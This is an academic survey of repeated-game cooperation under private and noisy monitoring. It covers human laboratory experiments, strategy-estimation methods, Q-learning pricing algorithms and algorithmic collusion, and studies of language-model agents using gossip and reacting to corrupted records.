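Real cartels have worked to exchange such information. Harrington and Skrzypacz modelled firms that truthfully report their sales and then make payments to one another based on the reports, and found that this agreement fitted cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins. Dvorak and Fehrler also cite Genesove and Mullin's study of an American sugar-refining cartel, whose members met weekly, partly to find out whether anyone had cheated.

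Such cases show that cartels valued communication, but it is hard to tell from them what the communication achieved. Outsiders usually cannot see the firms' private signals, and cartels avoid keeping records that a court could use against them.

### Talking in the laboratory

Dvorak and Fehrler avoided these problems by running an experiment with 458 participants. They combined three types of monitoring (perfect, public and private) with three types of communication (none, a chat before the first round, or a chat before every round), and assigned each participant to one of the nine combinations. Participants played seven repeated games, each with a different partner. The payoffs, δ and error rate were the same as in Dvorak and Fehrler's equilibrium. In the chats, participants could write whatever they liked, for two minutes before the first round and 40 seconds before each later round.

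The table gives results from the last three games, taken from Dvorak and Fehrler's 2018 working paper. The first three columns of figures show how many participants cooperated in round 1, and the last two show how far cooperation had fallen by round 11.

| Monitoring | No chat | Chat before the game | Chat before every round | Fall with chat before the game | Fall with chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
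| **Perfect** | 38% | 98% | 100% | 9 points | None |
| **Public** | 28% | 92% | 97% | 36 points | 13 points |
| **Private** | 43% | 96% | 98% | 36 points | 12 points |

A single chat got almost everyone to start by cooperating. Over all rounds of the last three games, it raised the cooperation rate by 66 percentage points under perfect monitoring, 44 under public monitoring and 54 under private monitoring. Dvorak and Fehrler concluded that one chat is enough for stable cooperation when players see each other's actions, but that players who see only noisy signals need to keep talking. The evidence that repeated chat slows the decline in cooperation under imperfect monitoring is strong over all seven games but statistically weaker in the last three.

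Repeated communication helped about as much under public monitoring as under private monitoring. Theory had suggested it would matter most under private monitoring, where it creates a common history that players under public monitoring already have. One reason for the similar effect may be that, although almost all pairs discussed cooperating, participants seldom proposed a punishment or agreed on how to react to a bad signal. Those who could chat only once then had to deal with the first bad signal without consulting their partner.

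Dvorak and Fehrler found that participants who could keep talking shared some, but not all, of their private information. Under private monitoring, they reported 45 per cent of the bad signals they received in the last three games. Their reports of signals were true 96 per cent of the time, although one in seven reports of a bad signal was false. Participants were more open about a first bad signal after unbroken cooperation, which 64 per cent of them reported.

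Talking also made participants more lenient. Under private monitoring, those who had cooperated and then seen a bad signal cooperated again 43 per cent of the time without chat, 59 per cent after a single chat and 73 per cent with repeated chat.

This experiment cannot isolate the effect of honest reporting because free conversation does much more than transmit signals. Participants who made small talk or encouraged their partners were also more likely to cooperate at the start of a game with repeated chat. The experiment in *Communication in Repeated Games Under Private Monitoring* is closer to the theory because players could communicate their private signals after each round. Most messages were truthful, but communication significantly increased cooperation only when the return to cooperation was low.

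### Whether people use correlated signals

In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested whether people can exploit the kind of correlation that Awaya and Krishna describe. They made all signals public, which is equivalent to having everyone report private signals truthfully. Each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and δ, *g* and *l* were all 0.8. In one group, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals were always identical if both players had chosen the same action, and independent otherwise.

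When signals are correlated, they differ only if exactly one player defected, so a player who cooperated knows that the partner defected. Two players can therefore cooperate until their signals differ and defect from then on. Two cooperators always receive matching signals, so they never punish each other by mistake. Bao and colleagues calculated that this strategy is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.54. With independent signals, cooperation would require a δ of at least 0.81, just above the value in the experiment, so they expected more cooperation in the correlated group.

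They recruited 144 participants and analysed 136, excluding one group of eight because a member had taken part in an earlier session. Everyone played seven games and could chat for two minutes before each. In the last three games, an estimated 56 per cent of participants in the correlated group based their decisions on whether the signals matched. Most of them used the permanent punishment just described, and the others defected only until the signals matched again.

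Yet the average cooperation rate was 78 per cent with correlated signals and 79 per cent with independent ones. Over the first five rounds of the last three games, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points in the correlated group and by only 9 in the independent group.

Correlated signals made players less forgiving. Some participants cooperated and then saw a bad signal about their partner and a good one about themselves. When signals were correlated, this combination proved that the partner had defected, and only 33 per cent of these participants cooperated in the next round. When signals were independent, the partner might have cooperated but been unlucky, and 79 per cent cooperated. An estimated 76 per cent of the independent group cooperated in every round.

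The harsh punishment would not have been needed if everyone in the correlated group had cooperated, but some participants defected, and many of their partners then stopped cooperating for the rest of the game. Few pairs had prepared for this, because participants rarely mentioned matching signals in their chats. Bao and colleagues could not fully explain why the independent group was so lenient, but suggested that chatting before the game may have helped partners connect and made them care more about each other's payoffs.

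## How people cooperate under private monitoring in the laboratory

Students in laboratory games with private signals cooperate about as often as students who see their partners' actions. They do so without knowing the theory, in which players with private signals need exact randomisation, long reviews or honest reports to cooperate. The most direct evidence comes from the experiment behind the running example, in which Aoyagi and colleagues varied only what players could see.

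### One game under three kinds of monitoring

Aoyagi and colleagues ran the experiment at New York University with 66 participants under perfect monitoring, 68 under public monitoring and 72 under private monitoring. Each session had 9 to 22 games, and participants got a new anonymous partner for each game. The longest game lasted 37 rounds. Payoffs were equally random in all three groups, so even under perfect monitoring, a participant whose partner cooperated received the lower amount one time in ten. After each game, participants saw the full record of both players' actions and signals, so all three groups had the same chance to learn.

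The table shows behaviour in the last four games, as reported in the 2015 working paper. The last column covers only the first five rounds of each game.

| Monitoring | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation over all rounds | Both players chose the same action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 65% | 46% | 72% |
| **Public** | 73% | 58% | 71% |
| **Private** | 61% | 46% | 66% |

Players coordinated even though their signals were private. After round 1, partners under private monitoring chose the same action about 12 percentage points more often than if they had acted independently. They also cooperated in round 1 significantly more often than earlier experiments would predict for a single-round game with the same payoffs.

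Participants under private monitoring still earned much less than they could have. Because *g* equals *l*, their average payoff equals their average cooperation rate, about 0.46 on a scale where full cooperation is worth 1. Two players using generous tit-for-tat could earn 0.96.

The results also do not rule out that private monitoring reduced cooperation somewhat. Cooperation over all rounds was 12 points higher under public than under private monitoring, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had only four sessions of each kind, and participants in the same session influenced one another, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

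### Inferring strategies from choices

A cooperation rate of 46 per cent could mean that about half the participants always cooperate, or that everyone cooperates about half the time. To find out which strategies people use, Aoyagi and colleagues applied the *strategy frequency estimation method*, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011.

The researcher first lists candidate strategies and works out what each would have done at every point in a participant's games, given the signals that person saw. The method assumes that each participant uses one strategy throughout and follows it with probability β at each choice, making a mistake otherwise. If *m* of a participant's *n* choices match a strategy, the probability of the whole record under that strategy is

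βᵐ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Small differences in the number of matches soon become decisive. Suppose that tit-for-tat matches 36 of a participant's 40 choices and grim trigger matches 30. If β is 0.85, roughly the estimate for private monitoring, the record is about 33,000 times as likely under tit-for-tat. A computer then searches for the value of β and the share of each strategy in the population that together make everyone's records most likely. Formally, it maximises

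Σᵢ ln [Σₛ φₛ Pᵢ(*s*)],

where φₛ is the share of strategy *s* and Pᵢ(*s*) is the probability of participant *i*'s record under it. The result describes the population and does not assign each person to a strategy with certainty.

Aoyagi and colleagues used 15 candidate strategies, none of which randomises. They classed a strategy as *lenient* if it does not always defect after a single bad signal, and as *forgiving* if it returns to cooperation after punishing. They measured a strategy's complexity by its number of *states*, the different situations a player has to tell apart. Permanent defection has one state and tit-for-tat has two.

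| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most common strategy** | Always defect (31%) | Always cooperate (20%) | Always defect (27%) |
| **Second** | Tit-for-tat (18%) | Always defect (19%) | Running tally (20%) |
| **Third** | Grim trigger (12%) | Two defections after two bad signals (16%) | Grim trigger after three bad signals (10%) |
| **Lenient strategies** | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| **Forgiving strategies** | 46% | 53% | 45% |
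| **Average number of states** | 2.17 | 2.54 | 2.64 |

The player continuously reviews the partner using a running tally that starts at zero. Each good signal adds one and each bad signal subtracts one, within limits of 2 and −2, and the player cooperates unless the tally is negative. The player therefore tolerates two bad signals in a row from a partner at the maximum, but punishes a new partner after a single bad signal.

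The evidence that participants used more complex strategies under public and private monitoring is fairly strong. Strategies with three or four states made up a third of the total under perfect monitoring and more than half under the other two. The difference in lenience between perfect and private monitoring could be due to chance when measured by strategy shares, but it also appears in participants' choices. Among participants who had always cooperated and had seen only good signals, the first bad signal reduced cooperation significantly more under perfect monitoring than under public or private monitoring.

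The findings on forgiveness are less clear. The working paper's abstract described strategies as less forgiving under private monitoring than under public monitoring, but the difference in shares was not significant. The abstract of the study Aoyagi and colleagues published in 2019 no longer mentioned forgiveness. It kept the conclusions about lenience and complexity, and added that these changes in strategy reduce the harm noise does to cooperation.

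### Retaliation when signals get worse

Under generous tit-for-tat, noisier signals require stronger retaliation. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, tested whether people behave this way. They gave half of their 224 University of Tokyo students signals that were right 90 per cent of the time and the other half signals that were right 70 per cent of the time. Everyone played five games, each with a 1 in 30 chance of ending after every round. The temptation to defect was small (*g* = *l* = 2/9), so a generous tit-for-tat equilibrium existed even with the less accurate signals.

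Participants cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds with the accurate signals and 60 per cent with the inaccurate ones. They responded to the signals, but the strength of their response did not follow the theory. Retaliation intensity is the difference between cooperation after good signals and cooperation after bad ones. The table compares its predicted value with two measurements.

| Signal accuracy | Predicted | Measured over all choices | Measured as an average of individuals |
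|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.235 | 0.365 | 0.297 |
| **70%** | 0.470 | 0.289 | 0.247 |

The measure that pools all choices partly reflects differences between people. Cooperative participants tend to see more good signals, so their choices count for more in the cooperation rate after good signals. Averaging across individuals corrects for this. By either measure, retaliation was somewhat stronger than necessary when signals were accurate and much too weak when they were inaccurate.

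A selfish partner could take advantage of this. A player who cooperates loses 10 points and gives the partner 55. Suppose participants respond only to the latest signal, at the average rates that Kayaba and colleagues measured for individuals. With accurate signals, a partner who always cooperates would then earn an average of about 54 points per round, and one who always defects about 51. With inaccurate signals, the averages would be about 40 for always cooperating and 45 for always defecting. Over an average game of 30 rounds with inaccurate signals, always defecting would bring an extra 140 points, worth about 130 yen.

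The same calculation also favours defection in the running example. Under private monitoring, Aoyagi and colleagues measured an average retaliation intensity of 0.295, below the 0.365 needed to make a partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A partner who cooperates gives up 0.357 in the current round and gains only about 0.29 in the next. Under perfect monitoring, retaliation was stronger, at 0.354, and exceeded the theoretical threshold of 0.292, so cooperating was more profitable than defecting. However, some participants remember more than one signal and may punish a defection in later rounds, which would reduce the gain from defecting.

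People therefore seem to treat a bad signal partly as evidence about the partner and react more strongly when the evidence is better. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that players feel more reason to respond when the partner's intention is clear. Matsushima and Toyama attributed the same pattern in an earlier experiment to the psychological burden of cooperating and of defecting. If people feel such burdens, a calculation based on money alone may overstate the temptation to exploit a lenient partner. In Kayaba and colleagues' experiment, only about 5 per cent of participants with inaccurate signals appeared to defect all the time, although doing so would have earned them more.

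### Waiting for more evidence or randomising

Both teams found that people often don't punish after a bad signal, but the teams explain this differently. Aoyagi and colleagues' estimates suggest that many people wait for further bad signals before they punish. According to Kayaba and colleagues, most people respond only to the latest signal, and after a bad one they sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect.

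The two habits give a partner different incentives. When signals are accurate, a partner who defects every other round will rarely produce two bad signals in a row, and can therefore exploit a player who waits for two. A player who randomises after each bad signal makes even isolated defections risky.

Kayaba and colleagues classed 63 per cent of participants with accurate signals and 78 per cent of those with inaccurate signals as playing some version of generous tit-for-tat. These figures include people who ignored the signals, for example by always cooperating. Without them, the shares are 53 and 59 per cent. Strategies that wait for several bad signals before defecting accounted for 38 and 21 per cent. Generous tit-for-tat's lead was not statistically significant with accurate signals and only marginally so with inaccurate ones. The most common single strategy with accurate signals, at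 16 per cent, combined the two approaches by waiting for two bad signals in a row and then defecting half the time.

Very few participants retaliated at the strength the equilibrium requires. Even counting strategies that came close, the share was 13 per cent with accurate signals and 5 per cent with inaccurate ones.

The list of candidate strategies explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a participant sees ten isolated bad signals and cooperates at random after six of them. If the list contains no random strategies, tit-for-tat matches only four of these choices, while a strategy that waits for two bad signals in a row matches six. The method will tend to classify the participant as waiting for two bad signals. Estimates based on Aoyagi and colleagues' list could contain this error.

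The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who keeps a running tally will defect after some bad signals but not others, depending on what came before. This can look like randomisation if the list of candidate strategies doesn't include a running tally. Of the 66 candidates Kayaba and colleagues used, 45 depend at most on the latest signal and 12 wait for several bad ones, but none is a running tally. That strategy accounted for a fifth of Aoyagi and colleagues' participants under private monitoring.

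One way to tell the two habits apart is to check whether the same person is more likely to defect after two bad signals in a row than after a good signal followed by a bad one. Someone who waits will be much more likely to do so, whereas someone playing generous tit-for-tat will not. Averages across people are a poor substitute for this test. Under private monitoring in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw a bad signal cooperated in the next round 47 per cent of the time if they had just cooperated, but only 11 per cent of the time if they had just defected. Generous tit-for-tat ignores the player's own last action, so one person using it would show no such gap. But a mixture of generous players and habitual defectors would produce one even if nobody remembered anything beyond the latest signal.

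People may also randomise in a way that depends on their own last action as well as on the signal. Dvorak and Fehrler work out when such *semi-grim* strategies form a belief-free equilibrium. A semi-grim player cooperates most often after cooperating and seeing a good signal, least often after defecting and seeing a bad one, and equally often in the two mixed cases. The table compares observed behaviour under private monitoring with a semi-grim equilibrium of the running example that has the same highest cooperation rate.

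| Own last action and signal | Observed cooperation | Semi-grim equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated, good signal** | 92% | 92% |
| **Cooperated, bad signal** | 47% | 65% |
| **Defected, good signal** | 35% | 65% |
| **Defected, bad signal** | 11% | 37% |

The order is roughly right, but observed cooperation falls much faster than predicted. Habitual defectors could again explain some of the difference. Neither team included semi-grim strategies in its list, so their estimates cannot show how many people use them.

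### Other kinds of noise

Lenience also appears when noise is public. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied a game in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, and both players saw the result. When cooperation was an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection, and many were also forgiving. Camerer and colleagues replicated the study in 2016, and FORRT's entry for the paper in an online atlas of replications lists the replication as successful.

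Fudenberg and colleagues' results also bear on the dispute about randomising, because only a small proportion of participants fitted the few generous tit-for-tat strategies they added to their list as a check. Kayaba and colleagues point out that their experiment differed in its payoffs, patience and signal accuracy, and that generous tit-for-tat matters more in theory when signals are private. In both experiments, waiting strategies became somewhat less common as noise increased, although more noise gives players a better reason to collect evidence.

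Noise reduced cooperation in some experiments but not in others. Aoyagi and colleagues found more cooperation under noisy public monitoring than under perfect monitoring. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that noise inhibited cooperation when players had to infer each other's actions from noisy payoffs. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, used a continuous public signal and found that payoffs fell as it became noisier. Participants earned less than the theoretical maximum when noise was low and more when it was high, but that maximum applies only to equilibria in which both players always respond to the signal in the same way. Other equilibria might allow higher payoffs. Still, the result under high noise resembles Kayaba and colleagues' finding that people with poor signals cooperate more than their partners'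 weak retaliation would justify.

### Changing partners

Duffy and Ochs (2009) compared participants who kept the same partner for a whole game with participants who were randomly rematched every round within a group of 6 or 14. Although everyone saw their current partner's action exactly, cooperation broke down in groups of both sizes.

Aoyagi and colleagues' participants had less accurate information but cooperated much more successfully. Although the two experiments differ in other ways, they suggest that a 10 per cent error rate harms cooperation less than the lack of a fixed partner.

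### What players believe

Researchers cannot tell from choices alone why a player cooperates after a bad signal. The player may believe the signal was false, expect the partner to forgive a defection, or dislike punishing. Some recent experiments therefore ask participants about their beliefs. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) found that people's beliefs about their partners' strategies continued to differ, which helps explain why groups do not settle on one equilibrium.

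*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) asks people for their strategies directly. In the experiment, 394 students at Purdue University chose from a menu of ten strategies in each of 25 repeated games and also reported their beliefs about others' choices. Before the first game, they had five minutes to test strategies against each other and tried about 16 pairs on average. With this design, researchers do not need to infer strategies from choices, but participants can only choose strategies on the menu.

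Neither experiment used noisy private signals. An experiment with such signals could ask players after each bad signal whether they thought their partner had defected and what they thought their partner had seen. The answers would help distinguish people who wait before responding because they doubt the evidence from people who tolerate defections for other reasons.

### Longer and less controlled relationships

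Games that last 10 or 30 rounds on average leave little time for long reviews. Kayaba and colleagues' participants may have been patient enough for reviews of about 20 rounds, but the estimation could not have identified such strategies, because no candidate strategy depended on more than three bad signals in a row. The finding that people did not wait longer when signals were less accurate therefore applies only to strategies with short memories.

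Laboratory players also know things that people elsewhere usually have to guess. The instructions give the error rate and the chance that the game will continue, and signal errors are independent by design. Aoyagi and colleagues' participants also learned after every game whether their suspicions had been correct. A firm that suspects a rival of secret price-cutting may never find out whether it was right, so it may not learn how often a bad signal is false.

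The stakes in these experiments are also small. Participants at New York University earned about $33 on average for a session of less than two hours, and a student who lost a partner's cooperation soon got a new partner, whereas a supplier or cartel member could lose years of profit. Kayaba and colleagues note that long punishments are prominent in real cartels, but only 13 to 14 per cent of their participants used such strategies. Student experiments cannot show whether experienced managers would be equally lenient with so much more to lose.

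## How learning algorithms and language models act on incomplete observations

In laboratory experiments, the instructions explain the signals people will receive, but a software agent may have to work out what cooperation means in its environment from its own results alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, built an early agent for this situation. It tracks only the reward it has collected so far and never tries to infer what its partner did.

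### Judging a partner by results

The agent first learns two ways of playing through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Copies of the agent play each other. To learn selfish play, each copy tries to increase its own reward, and to learn cooperative play, each tries to increase the sum of both rewards. Simulated games then give two averages: ρ_CC, the agent's reward per round when both sides cooperate, and ρ_CD, its reward when it cooperates with a selfish partner. From these the designer sets a threshold,

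T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures leniency. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above T and plays selfishly otherwise. In the running example ρ_CC is 1 and ρ_CD is −0.357, so α = 0.05 gives a threshold of about 0.93.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards do not depend on the starting position. If the partner always cooperates, both players eventually get the average reward from mutual cooperation, because bad luck can keep the agent's average reward below the threshold T only for a limited time. If the partner's behavior keeps that average below T permanently, the agent ends up playing selfishly, and the partner gets no more than it would from mutual selfishness.

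Neither guarantee covers a partner who cheats a little. With α = 0.05, a partner in the running example could defect in just under one round in twenty forever without crossing the threshold. Because the average covers the whole game, earlier cooperation also offsets later defections. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, the partner could defect about 50 times in a row before the agent reacted.

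The rule also avoids the problem that made grim trigger fail, because the designer commits the agent in advance to punishing even after bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer asked whether the rule was good to commit to, not whether two agents using it would be in equilibrium.

For games of limited length, they replaced T with a threshold for each moment, calculated from simulated games. They also used a low percentile of the cooperators' rewards instead of the average, so that ordinary bad luck would seldom trigger selfish play. They tested the agent in Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Young fish are worth 1 point, but those that swim to the other side mature and are worth 3, so each agent cooperates by leaving young fish for the other. The agent kept cooperating with cooperative partners and soon limited its losses against selfish ones.

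The second test used a version of the video game Pong in which the scorer gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the players do best together if neither scores. It compared the agent with a more computationally demanding one that watches the partner's actions and estimates their expected effects. In a risky variant, each score took 20 points from the opponent with probability 0.1 and otherwise took none. The expected loss was the same, but actual losses were much weaker evidence of whether the partner was cooperating. After a selfish partner had scored five times, there was still a 59 per cent chance that the opponent had lost nothing.

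| Points per game | Standard: reward-based agent | Standard: action-based agent | Risky: reward-based agent | Risky: action-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff against a copy of itself** | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| **Loss to a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly** | 4.6 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| **Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting** | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

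In the risky game, the reward-based agent's partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. The games lasted only 1,000 steps, and the agent needed longer to detect its losses. Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that agents need to consider both outcomes and intentions. Under private monitoring, however, an agent cannot see its partner's actions.

### Learning from noisy payoffs

Peysakhovich and Lerer fixed the rule for responding to a partner before the game began. In *Q-learning*, an agent learns how to respond during play. It keeps an estimate Q(*a*) of the value of each action *a*, and after taking that action and receiving reward *r*, changes the estimate to

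(1 − η)Q(*a*) + η[(1 − δ)*r* + δ max Q],

where η is the speed of learning and max Q is the highest of its current estimates. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes experiments at random.

Economists have studied such learners mainly as pricing software. Calvano and co-authors reported in 2020 that two Q-learners in a simulated market reached prices well above the competitive level. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, they found the same under imperfect monitoring in 2021. Compte (2023) notes in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* that the payoff shocks in the second experiment were common to the sellers. The experiment therefore did not test Stigler's problem, in which each seller's bad luck is private.

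Compte compared the two kinds of shock in a prisoner's dilemma with *g* = 1/2 and *l* = 1. In each round, each learner wins either 5 or nothing, with a 90 per cent chance of winning if both cooperate, 50 per cent if one does and 20 per cent if neither does. Cooperating costs 2.5. The learners respond only to their own payoffs. In one version a single draw decides both prizes, and in the other each learner has a separate draw. The table shows how often both cooperated.

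| Rate of random experiments | Shared luck | Private luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 5% |
| 10% | 23% | 8% |
| 15% | 15% | 9% |
| 25% | 6% | 6% |

Spells of mutual cooperation lasted about equally long in both versions, but the learners escaped mutual defection faster when luck was shared. When two defectors have bad luck at the same time, both lower their estimates of defection, so they may try cooperation together and get a higher payoff. With private luck, one usually tries cooperation while the other is still defecting, and the attempt fails. The learners thus have the same difficulty coordinating as players who use trigger strategies with private signals, even though the learners don't reason about each other.

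A small built-in preference for cooperation overcame much of this difficulty. Compte let each learner's designer add a fixed bonus to the estimated value of cooperating. At a 10 per cent rate of experiments, there were equilibria in which both designers chose a bonus of 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08. With private luck, these bonuses raised the average payoff from 0.12 to between 0.56 and 0.88, on a scale where full cooperation is worth 1. Payoffs with shared luck were similar. Compte tested for equilibrium only among seven bonus sizes, so the results do not show that the learners could withstand every rival strategy.

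### Why a price drop does not prove punishment

High prices alone do not show that pricing algorithms cooperate conditionally, so Calvano and co-authors (2020) forced one algorithmic seller to undercut the other for a single round. Both sellers could observe the previous round's prices exactly. The rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

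Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern and tested the interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, switched off learning and examined the finished strategies. On average, prices had settled 67 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When one seller was forced to undercut, the rival then cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the undercut cost the seller money in 92 per cent of them.

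However, a forced price *increase*, which benefits the rival, also led the rival to cut its price in 960 pairs. Prices then returned to their old level, as they did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found that algorithms respond to price increases and undercuts in the same way. The rival's price cuts could still be punishment, because a punishment scheme may treat any departure from the agreed price as a violation.

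The return to high prices has a mechanical explanation. Once learning stops, the last two prices determine the next two. With 15 possible prices for each seller, there are only 225 combinations, so every pair of sellers must eventually repeat a cycle. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 starting points led to a single cycle, so the pair returns to its usual prices after any disturbance. Even pairs with randomly generated strategies returned in 70 per cent of trials, although they took longer than trained pairs, which returned in 99 per cent.

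Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also gave the trained sellers new partners. When the partner used grim trigger and began with a cooperative price, 77 per cent of sellers undercut it within four rounds and triggered permanent punishment. When sellers from different training runs met, prices fell to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The sellers had learned to coordinate with one particular partner and had no general way of punishing cheats. The format of their strategies allowed for such punishment, since the researchers wrote working punishment rules in it by hand.

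The most direct test of deterrence was to calculate the best possible reply to each trained strategy. This reply could involve many deviations, not just a single undercut followed by a return to the old strategy. It raised discounted profits by 17.5 per cent on average, and both sellers were already using a best reply in only one pair. High prices lasted because the learners stopped experimenting before they discovered the profitable deviations.

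A price drop after an undercut is therefore weak evidence of conditional cooperation. Stronger evidence would show that the response makes all deviations unprofitable, including those lasting several rounds. This standard is demanding because the calculation assumes that a cheat knows the rival's entire strategy and that the rival has stopped learning. Calvano and co-authors had reported that about half their pairs were in equilibrium along the usual path of play. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, the gain from the best reply fell to 10.4 per cent. The audit covers only exact observation. Noisy demand would make price drops even harder to interpret, because in Green and Porter's model a price war can follow weak demand even when nobody has cheated.

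### Language models and gossip

A language-model agent reads the rules and the history as text and replies with an action, without needing thousands of practice rounds. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents help strangers when only the stranger sees what they do. In each round of their donation game, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The two then switch roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice.

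Zhu and colleagues argue that without communication, universal refusal is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Let V be the donor's expected payoff from the next round on. Helping is worth −*c* + δV and refusing is worth δV. The recipient is the only witness and will never meet the donor again, so the donor's choice cannot change V, and refusing is better by *c*. The same comparison applies after every history.

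This proof omits an indirect way that refusal could hurt the donor. Under contagion strategies, one refusal can start a chain of others that eventually reaches the original donor. The conclusion therefore also requires assuming that such chains never return to the donor. That is plausible with random matching in an unlimited population, which the game needs anyway if it continues forever and no two players meet twice.

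Public gossip can make cooperation an equilibrium when δ is at least *c*/*b*, provided that recipients truthfully announce what donors did and donors help only those whom nobody has reported for refusing. Recipients neither gain nor lose from their own reports, so they are willing to tell the truth but have no strict incentive to do so, as in the 1998 theorems on communication.

The experiment used eight models from 2024 and 2025, with δ = 0.99 and five runs per model. The table shows how often donors helped.

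| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0% | 94% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model, though results for the last three varied widely between runs. The instructions made the purpose of gossip fairly obvious by telling agents to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and by warning donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message visible to everyone. Recipients wrote a short message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. When Zhu and colleagues replaced these messages with a 0 or 1 with no agreed meaning, cooperation fell sharply.

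Agents also coped with some deliberate lies. In one test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the attackers earned less than the ordinary agents. But the monitoring in this experiment was private without being noisy. Recipients always saw the donor's action correctly, so no agent had to decide whether an honest witness had made a mistake.

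### Corrupted records and anonymous totals

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) introduced errors, but everyone saw the same ones. Groups of agents, all running the same model, played a stag hunt in which the joint project succeeded if enough of them joined. A member of a successful project got 4, a member of a failed one got 0, and an agent who stayed out got 2. The agents chose in turn, and each could read the earlier choices and the reasons given for them. For some agents, the simulator reversed the choice and had the model write a new reason to match. The other agents did not know this.

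In groups of five that needed three participants, the results changed as follows when the number of corrupted agents rose from one to four:

| | One agent corrupted | Four agents corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Original choices would have succeeded** | 97% | 78% |
| **Project actually succeeded** | 97% | 12% |

Most of the collapse came directly from the simulator reversing agents' choices. If all five agents choose to join and the simulator reverses four of the choices, only one participant remains. The agents also became less willing to join as corruption increased. Their probability of joining tended to be about 5 percentage points higher for each 10-point increase in the share of earlier public choices that were to join. But this is only a correlation, and the five-agent groups had no comparison condition without corruption.

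The reversed choices also determined the payoffs, so the public record accurately showed what happened, though not what the agents had chosen. This resembles the human experiment in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's move in public, and is quite different from a false private signal about a partner who really cooperated. Agents in a stag hunt can also sustain cooperation without threatening punishment.

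In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) changed what agents could observe without adding errors to the observations. Their agents, based on Gemini Pro, repeatedly chose how much to produce or how much to bid for a shared resource. In a two-firm production game, both agents began at the single-round equilibrium quantity of 5 and reached the jointly best quantity of 3.75 by the fifth round. When the experimenters made one agent produce 5.625, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after its partner made a large concession.

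Larger groups also cooperated when agents could see each other's individual choices, but not when they saw only the total. Yao and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour when they saw only the total as somewhat erratic and give no figures. Since an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and the total, Yao and colleagues conclude from the difference that the agents care about fairness and are not entirely rational.

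The theory of public monitoring suggests another explanation. An agent who sees only a total cannot tell who produced too much, so it cannot punish that member alone. Agents could still have punished the whole group, because an exact total reveals that someone has deviated. But that requires more coordination than matching one partner, and in the paper's model of the two conditions, agents who see only the total also do not know how many others there are. The evidence that cooperation arose spontaneously is also limited, because an example prompt for the bidding game explained the benefits of bidding low together and advised agents to match low bids and punish high ones.

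### Weak links between evidence and action

An agent might respond badly to signals because it draws the wrong conclusion from them, or because it draws the right one but chooses badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) separates these possibilities in three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the paper's repeated games, the models saw every past action exactly but had to infer how likely a fixed opponent was to choose each of two actions.

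The researchers trained simple linear predictors, called *probes*, to estimate these hidden facts from a model's internal activity just before it chose an action. They call these estimates the model's internal beliefs. In four of five tasks across three types of game, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions. An agent's stated suspicion of a partner may therefore be a poor guide to the information inside it.

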